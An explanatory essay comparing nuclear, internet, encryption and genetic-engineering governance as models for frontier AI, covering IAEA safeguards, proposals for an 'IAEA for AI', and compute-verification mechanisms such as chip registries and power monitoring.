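# Existing Governance Regimes as Models for Advanced AI, and Their Limits

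## What makes one technology's rules a model for another's

A regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which states or firms govern one field. Civil aviation's regime includes airworthiness standards, authorities that enforce them, and a practice of reporting mishaps so that others can learn from them. Nuclear energy's regime is built around a treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states comply with it. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models and their expected successors. It has only the beginnings of a regime. People who want to build the rest usually start from a field that already has rules, but they disagree about which field to choose. The answer depends on physical facts as much as on politics, so it helps to know what an AI system consists of.

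### The parts of an AI system

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Training takes data, algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure for training it), skilled people and compute (processing power). Specialised chips supply the compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

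According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a computer file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rated compute, data, algorithms, talent and trained models on four properties: whether outsiders can detect them, whether a holder can keep others from using them, whether anyone can measure them, and whether a few firms control the supply. Compute scored high on all four. A large cluster draws dozens of megawatts and needs an industrial building with its own cooling. Inspectors can count chips, and only one firm can use a chip at a time. When the paper appeared, a single company, TSMC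 in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. Data and algorithms scored low on detection. Talent scored low on measurement, and civil liberties limit what a government may do about it. Trained models had mixed scores, because few organisations can make them but outsiders can hardly detect or measure them.

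Files, unlike chips, have a "copy problem". Once somebody publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can duplicate it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Model weights have the same problem. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, so a person who steals or downloads the weights skips the expensive step. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, cannot recall it.

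Capability can also spread without anyone copying the model file. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it depends on an existing stronger model, and serving millions of users still takes data centres full of chips. Control over chips therefore mostly affects who builds a capability first and who runs it at scale, and does much less to restrict someone with a single copy.

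### Four precedents compared

People look to precedents partly because time is short. States took decades to build the nuclear regime, which still has significant gaps, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the pace of AI presses governments to move faster than that. Institutions also tend to develop after a shocking event, whereas *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that AI governance must develop its capacity ahead of time. An existing regime at least offers a design whose faults people already know. Analogies also help people understand a new technology, explain its effects to others and think up policies for it, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

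By 2023 several precedents were competing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the IAEA. Others wanted the openness of the early internet, and others again a moratorium like the one biologists once imposed on themselves. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, picked four technologies largely because influential people were already citing them. These are some of the features on which he compared them ("dual-use" means usable for both peaceful and harmful ends):

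| Technology | Risk to safety or security? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical assets that someone can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so as time went on | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on the date. The internet gets a "no" on risk because nobody saw much danger to human safety at its inception. Genetic engineering gets a "no" on dual use because Vermeer is describing the biotechnology policies of the mid-1970s, and he warns that later changes complicate the lesson. A technology's entries can change as it ages, so a model chosen once may not remain suitable.

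The histories behind the table differ considerably. States ran nuclear governance and concentrated on material they could monitor. With encryption, the United States tried to restrict software and mathematical knowledge, but motivated users got hold of both anyway. For the internet, the American government paid for the early research and bought the early products, then deliberately left standards to private bodies that work through open requests for comment. Those bodies could refuse the government's requests, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when the United States asked it to modify protocols to give the authorities lawful access to communications.

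In genetic engineering, scientists restrained themselves. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms, but stopped certain experiments because they worried that a modified microbe might spread and cause cancer. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under restrictions. Similar calls for restraint over editing human embryos worked less well. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, violating his country's regulations. Vermeer thinks restraint worked better in the earlier case because the dispute was narrow and technical and involved a small community, while the later one was ethical and involved more people and more money. He expects a moratorium on AI research to fail because it lacks the same consensus, and notes that many signatories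 of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it themselves.

He writes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them", and his choice of model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor, then parts of the nuclear model may suit it, provided the parties agree on the danger. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave most governance to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous and also easy to build, he would look to genetic engineering, with trusted public institutions turning researchers' shared norms into guidelines, and he warns against repeating the encryption controls.

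A frontier model fits more than one of these descriptions. While a company is training it, the nuclear conditions hold fairly well because training is enormously expensive and the chips can be counted. Once someone releases or steals the weights, any danger the model posed remains, but it is cheap to run. Vermeer does say that different kinds of AI may need different rules, "provided that AI R&D can effectively be separated in this way". The suggestion depends heavily on that condition, which may be hard to meet because a general-purpose model uses the same weights to write poetry and find software flaws.

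### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Nuclear technology gets the most attention as a possible model for governing AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on it for lessons about AI. She sorted them by the problem they address: how societies handle a transformative technology in its early years, how rival powers compete and deter one another, what international institutions and agreements might look like, and how a single country regulates safety. The usual objection to all these comparisons is that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware developed by states, while AI is general-purpose software developed by private firms, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's risks.

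Hatz accepts the differences but denies that they settle the matter. In her reading, the nuclear analogy is useful in at least three ways that don't require close similarity. First, it provides concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which scholars have reworked into a theory of how rival AI powers might deter each other. Second, it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American postwar plan for international control of atomic energy because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would invite rejection for the same reason. Third, it makes bold options possible to discuss, since serious people once proposed to Churchill and Roosevelt that nations put atomic energy under international control. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI also counts, for her, as a lesson.

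This is a good defence of careful scholarship but a weaker one of the analogy in general, because Hatz's selection rules left out works that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to how politicians and executives use the comparison. She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples come from official rhetoric. A congressional commission's 2024 report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to address the threats from advanced AI.

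Gibbons also compares who makes the decision. An American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company likewise makes a consequential decision when releasing a model. But the harm from a model comes later, when users put it to malicious ends. She grants that the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person, but it is a poor guide to where the harm happens.

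AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a state either has a nuclear arsenal or lacks one, and even a crude bomb changes its position in the world. It adds that firms have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent work, and should come before international frameworks. These objections don't refute Hatz's claim that the nuclear record can teach something, but they are reasons not to base the case for either a race or a treaty on the comparison alone.

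### Six tests for a borrowed rule

Asking what made a rule work for another technology, and whether AI shares that feature, is more productive than arguing about whether AI "is like" that technology, since those arguments are rarely settled. Six questions cover most of this comparison.

1. Countable input: is there a scarce input that someone can count? Nuclear inspectors can account for fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the heart of a bomb, in a way that nobody can account for knowledge of physics.
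2. Clear line: is there a line between what is allowed and what is forbidden? American export officials once drew one through encryption products according to the strength of the encryption.
3. Timely detection: can anyone see a breach in time to act? Other researchers knew about the embryo editing that came to light in 2018 and did not stop it, so punishment came after the births.
4. Reason to join: do the parties have a reason to enter the arrangement and to stay? Laboratories in universities and industry observed the 1970s DNA moratorium universally, whereas North Korea left the nuclear treaty in 2003, an episode that *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) uses to show how fragile voluntary arrangements are.
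5. Speed of updating: can the rules keep pace with the technology? Internet engineers revise their standards through a standing process of open comment, while American encryption controls lasted some two decades as online commerce outgrew them.
6. Tolerance of a single failure: how much harm follows if the rule fails once? Aviation, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes, accepts that some failures will occur and invests heavily in learning from each, but a nuclear secret stays lost.

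A regime need not pass all six to be worth having. The answers also affect one another; slow detection, for example, matters much more when the damage is permanent than when one failure does little harm. Even the nuclear regime, which is strong on counting, has relied on outside help to detect cheating. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the detection of Iraq's covert programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

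So far, AI fits existing models in some ways but not others. Regulators can count chips as an input, but unlike nuclear material, chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* contrasts AI with nuclear incidents and disease outbreaks, which have fairly clear boundaries, whereas an AI-related disruption that starts in cybersecurity may go on to compromise biosafety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes pre-release model audits as a moving target because capabilities change so quickly. People also disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

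### Whole regimes and single parts

Copying a whole regime, including its treaty, agency, inspectors and penalties, assumes that AI resembles the original field in every way that matters. Few scholars recommend it. Many of the works in Hatz's review call it inappropriate to replicate any single institution, and several propose combining functions from different ones. Some scholars expect a "regime complex", in which bodies partly overlap and none is in overall charge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises one scheme that uses different precedents for different functions: the climate panel for scientific assessment, the IAEA or the Financial Action Task Force for standards and monitoring, the vaccine alliance Gavi for access, and the physics laboratory CERN for joint safety research.

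Other proposals borrow specific practices. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* takes independent review from clinical trials and the exchange of incident reports from aviation, without equating chatbots with drugs or aeroplanes. Accepting a rule for counting chips doesn't require accepting the nuclear analogy, and readers who like the analogy may still doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work.

But the parts of a regime often depend on one another, and a proposal can borrow one part without the others that made it effective. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* pairs the nuclear practice of materials accounting with logs that record who has accessed an AI model and how they use it. Record-keeping transfers easily enough to AI, but nuclear records describe a physical stock that inspectors can check, and a kilogram that leaves one site is missing from it. A file of weights can be copied without removing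 the original, and while the log may record the first download, it will not record the copies that the downloader makes at home.

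## The nuclear nonproliferation bargain

Nuclear inspectors need a government's consent to enter a country, and most governments gave it as part of an exchange. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 has two classes of member. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections to verify this. In return, they receive help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament.

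The two sides gave up very different things. The five kept their arsenals, and the disarmament promise has no deadline. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China at first declined to join, and so did India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

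Other states signed partly for reasons outside the treaty. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. Governments also wanted some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb, which regional agreements helped provide. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one that banned nuclear weapons from the region. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, nuclear supplier countries tightened their export rules. By 1975 the NPT had grown from 46 members to 91, and it now has about 190.

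### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and sets up a national accounting system whose records the agency can check. It also completes a questionnaire about each facility's layout, material flow and measurement methods. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary says that a state should send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors later compare the finished building with the declared design, and may keep checking it until decommissioning.

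The accounting resembles a shop's stocktake. The state divides its facilities into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. At intervals the operator measures what is there and works out the "material unaccounted for":

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock*

At a reactor, where fuel comes in countable assemblies, the result should be zero. Plants that process powders and liquids rarely get exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA therefore uses statistics to decide which discrepancies to investigate. In its 2001 glossary, the chance of a false alarm is usually 5% or less. Under the same glossary, inspectors plan their sampling for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high confidence, or 20% where they accept low confidence.

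The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. This isotope makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Target for detecting a diversion |
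|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection targets in the last column, which the IAEA calls timeliness goals, come from the 2001 glossary. The agency may relax them for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. The targets are looser than they look, because a state that diverted plutonium metal and had everything else ready could finish the weapon components in ten days, about three weeks before the detection deadline, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The targets are a compromise between what would be safe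 and how often inspectors can visit.

Between visits, the agency relies on surveillance cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or piece of equipment. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, but the agency lists it as a possible anomaly, along with a refusal to let inspectors in.

Inspectors compare the records with the material. They count items, take samples for laboratory analysis and collect environmental samples. The 2022 glossary lists tricks they have to look out for, such as putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, overstating a shipment, or borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that plutonium and highly enriched uranium have measurable signatures, and that routine inspections can find even tiny traces.

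All of this tests whether a declaration is correct, but it's much less useful for testing whether the declaration is complete, as the IAEA learned in the early 1990s when Iraq's covert weapons programme came to light. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state supplies more information and gives inspectors wider access. If they find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then reduce some routine inspections. But the protocol is voluntary. According to Robichaud, 140 states have it in force.

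The IAEA can't punish a state that breaks the rules. It reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual nations, especially the great powers. The Security Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

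### Forecasts and results

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the five recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. According to Asterisk, the secret study behind Kennedy's warning named eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did (South Africa later dismantled its six warheads), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The forecasters were badly wrong in expecting many other countries to follow as costs fell.

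The assumption had been that any country able to build a bomb would build one. About two dozen countries now keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge but have not gone further. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. The regime influenced those decisions through sanctions and export rules, which made a bomb more expensive, and alliances, which made it less necessary, but nobody can say how many of those governments would have abstained anyway. A regime that works mainly by persuasion will also be less effective against a government that has already decided to build a bomb.

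Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a treaty member under IAEA inspection, and UN teams dismantled the programme only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War. Afina and Lewis call the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from this case. That is fair for declared material, but the safeguards also failed in Syria, where in 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that the government had never declared to inspectors.

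North Korea was a different kind of failure, because the IAEA did discover that the country had secretly extracted plutonium. Years of negotiation and pressure followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

In Iran, the regime worked for a while. Whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, inspectors confirmed violations, and the agency's report to the Security Council led to economic sanctions. As Wasil recounts, the sanctions triggered negotiations, which produced a deal in which Iran agreed to cut back its programme and accept extensive inspection in exchange for relief. The deal took effect in 2016, but two years later the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions, arguing that the deal conceded too much and that its inspection provisions were too weak. Supporters disputed both criticisms. The US withdrawal left the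 deal much weaker.

### The regime after the strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities for 12 days, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites since. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile that worries it most, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to locate this stockpile for well over a year.

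Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors visit it. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting that month. Iran cited security concerns and said the United States was offering a reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

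The dispute also caused the treaty's 2026 review conference to fail. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks but could not agree on an eight-page document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to one paragraph, which said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and complained that the drafters had removed earlier language condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. It was the third consecutive review conference to end without agreement, which the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called "disastrous for this regime".

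Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, takes a narrower view. All three conferences stalled over a single regional issue, and he thinks review conferences can't ignore such issues but shouldn't focus on them. Failing to agree on a document doesn't release members from the treaty, and members at the conference still expressed general support for it. But the divisions go beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing disagreements over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

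The strikes may do more lasting damage than the failed conference, because they affect governments' reasons for accepting inspection. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, attacked facilities that a member had placed under safeguards. Other governments might conclude that cheating is dangerous, or instead that telling inspectors where their facilities are gives an enemy a list of targets.

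### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Since OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023, the idea has come to mean several things. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, gives the clearest specification in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Its two main elements are access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the largest data centres are and visit them to check that nobody was removing chips or smuggling out model weights. They would also audit the biggest AI systems against agreed safety and security standards. Almost every government would have to trust the inspectors to report facts and not favour a side.

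AI executives have made vaguer suggestions. In February 2026, Sam Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate the work. He also warned against centralising the technology in one company or country, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*.

In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He was answering a question, not presenting a written plan. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane thought the body could resemble the IAEA and could start by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards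 and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating. A network of institutes could usefully agree on how to test a model, but that falls short of giving inspectors a right to enter buildings.

Altman returned to the subject in the *Financial Times* in July, proposing a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This comes closest to the NPT's exchange, since members would accept restrictions and receive technology. But access is worth most to countries that can't build frontier models themselves, so a country with strong AI companies, such as China, would gain less. The offer also includes no equivalent of the disarmament promise, or of the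 security guarantees that made it easier for American allies to give up the bomb.

Governments are divided. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The US government has shown little enthusiasm for anything binding. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes it as open to voluntary cooperation but opposed to formal global structures. The agreement that American technology executives signed with Trump in September focused on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

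Even so, the IAEA's emergency centre would be fairly easy to copy. It spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis and lets countries ask for help. Wasil suggests that a similar body could keep communication channels open for AI crises and check that developers have emergency plans. Governments could set this up without first agreeing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

### The critics' case

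In an AI Frontiers essay on nonproliferation, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz regard the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A few countries control materials that bomb-makers need and supply them only for peaceful purposes. This works as long as nobody can get the materials elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz think chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but a poor substitute, because smugglers already move them and China may in time learn to make its own. They also raise the copy problem. And if open-source models that trail the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling frontier models won't control the uses that matter.

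Their objection about AI's general usefulness may be harder to answer. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and a country can have nuclear power without the bomb. Sweden gave up very little economically when it decided against nuclear weapons. A government that agreed to forgo advanced AI would be giving up something useful in almost every industry, so an AI treaty would have to provide far more in return or require far less.

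Afina and Lewis argue that IAEA-style verification wouldn't work for AI. A bomb needs particular materials in particular forms, and those materials can be traced, whereas AI is intangible software that companies increasingly design for mass use. They also wrote, in 2023, that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. New evidence could overturn that claim, but it wouldn't make software easier to trace. Still, their argument about tracing applies mainly to models that have already spread, since they accept that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI products, with staged releases and audits, and an international scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change.

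Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle than people often suggest, because many nuclear power stations are private too. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and each state answers for the companies on its territory. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, although companies would worry about what inspectors might learn.

The lack of a clear boundary between civil and military AI is a more serious problem. IAEA inspectors check whether material has left peaceful use, but the same AI model can serve a hospital and an army without anything leaving the building. Robichaud adds that separating the two isn't the main difficulty, since AI safety experts are equally worried about powerful civilian systems that don't do what their makers intended. Confirming that a system is entirely civilian therefore wouldn't show that it is safe. Experts agree on what a reactor accident is,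 but Robichaud sees no such consensus about which AI activities are unsafe.

### Where the nuclear line came from

Supporters of the analogy can reply that nuclear technology has no natural line between civilian and military use either. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the NPT lets its members have one. Robichaud writes that a state can follow the rules and still come within "a screw's turn" of assembling a weapon.

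The official quantities are also partly conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the two make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. It is already short of money, so any change is politically charged. Even the list of materials is negotiable. The IAEA's board can add to it, but under the standard safeguards agreement an addition applies to a state only once that state accepts it.

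The nuclear precedent is good evidence that AI can have rules without a natural threshold. Governments could choose a level of training compute, argue about it as they argued about uranium, and then enforce it. But an AI agency would have to renegotiate its limit repeatedly. The IAEA still uses the values for enriched uranium that it published in 1980, because the amount of uranium in a bomb hasn't changed much. Better algorithms, however, let developers get the same performance from less compute, so in a few years a training run under the limit could produce a model that would once have needed a run well over it.

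### What inspection leaves unsettled

Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI. He thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. His reservation comes from Iran. At the time of the June 2025 strikes, he wrote that the IAEA had access and credibility and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but "bombs are still falling".

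Brundage thinks inspection works best where interests already overlap. Almost nobody wants AI systems to escape human control or help people make biological weapons, so governments might agree on minimum standards and let auditors check them. That would reassure each side that its rivals weren't abandoning all caution. But when a country decides it would be safer breaking the rules, as Iran may have done, other governments still have to decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, even if the inspectors' report is accurate. Brundage thinks the 2025 crisis might not have happened if the Iran deal had survived, which again suggests that the political agreement mattered more than the inspections that supported it.

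An AI agency would also face an enforcement problem that the IAEA has largely avoided. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear-weapon states submit only selected facilities to safeguards, under voluntary agreements, and may withdraw material from them. The most dangerous AI work is likely to happen in the leading countries, above all the United States and China, so an agency that exempted them would leave that work uninspected. Both also have vetoes in the Security Council, so referring either of them there would achieve little.

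Inspectors would also struggle with what Brundage calls the "last mile". In Iran they could measure large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether the government had decided to build a weapon. With AI, it may be feasible to monitor the ten largest data centres but much harder to monitor the top thousand. It may also be hard to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

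There might also be less time to respond to violations of an AI agreement. In nuclear planning, "breakout time" is the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one, and the Iran deal aimed to keep it at around a year so that diplomats could respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or seconds, although others might take months. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but says nobody knows how feasible that is or which risks it would work for.

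## Verifying limits on AI development

Chips are the obvious candidate for inspectors to measure in AI. Enriching uranium changes it physically, and inspectors can detect the change. But the same chip can answer a hospital's queries and then help train a frontier model, and it will look no different afterward. Inspectors would therefore have to know both where the chips are and how much training they have done.

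Engineers work out the amount of training by multiplication:

*Training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

The total computation a developer uses depends on the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), and how long they run. A rule can cap this total, but a developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer, so inspectors have to track time as well as hardware.

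### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. She assessed how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She took no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

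She gives a high rating to the Open Source Information System, the IAEA's database of public information. Twice a day, software searches the web for chosen keywords and collects news reports, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts. It tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. A similar system for monitoring AI could collect model releases, patent filings and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

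Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already do something similar when they publish "system cards" describing a new model's capabilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add incident reports, results from adversarial testing and news of outside audits. Such reporting depends on the companies' willingness, although she thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them.

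The physical inventory listing gets a low rating. The IAEA's version itemises all the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity, form and exact location. A data-centre operator could similarly submit a confidential list of its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Operators presumably know what they have bought, but no international body can make them report it.

The tool closest to nuclear accounting is the least feasible for now, for institutional reasons. The database is feasible because nobody has to agree to it, but that also limits what it can establish. It might show that a company has bought far more chips than its published models would need, but not what the extra chips were used for. Krawec recommends checking several sources of information against one another, as the IAEA does, but for AI there are currently no inspection results to compare.

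### Monitoring from outside the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists at least as a functional prototype, while a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along. These mechanisms matter most for an agreement between states:

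| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Currently deployable | Takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for finding large sites; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term with a deceptive one | Untested against deliberate disguise |
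| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure identification of each chip needs more research |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware | An adversary might build equipment to fake the signal |
| Limits on networking between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | New training methods need less bandwidth |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
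| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Not yet provably secure |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Years to design, and longer to replace older chips |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

A chip registry would work much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Each advanced chip would get an identifier at the factory, and the registry would record its sale, installation and destruction, so that inspectors could check the chips in a data centre against the records. Fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so there are few places where a chip could be made without being registered.

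A smuggler could still move a registered chip. A trusted server can check the chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide network, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Power use is easier to observe, and infrared sensors can detect a large cluster's heat from a distance. But a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for this kind of monitoring, whereas the IAEA sets one in advance for its statistical tests. Smaller training runs hardly stand out. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is no more than many commercial buildings use.

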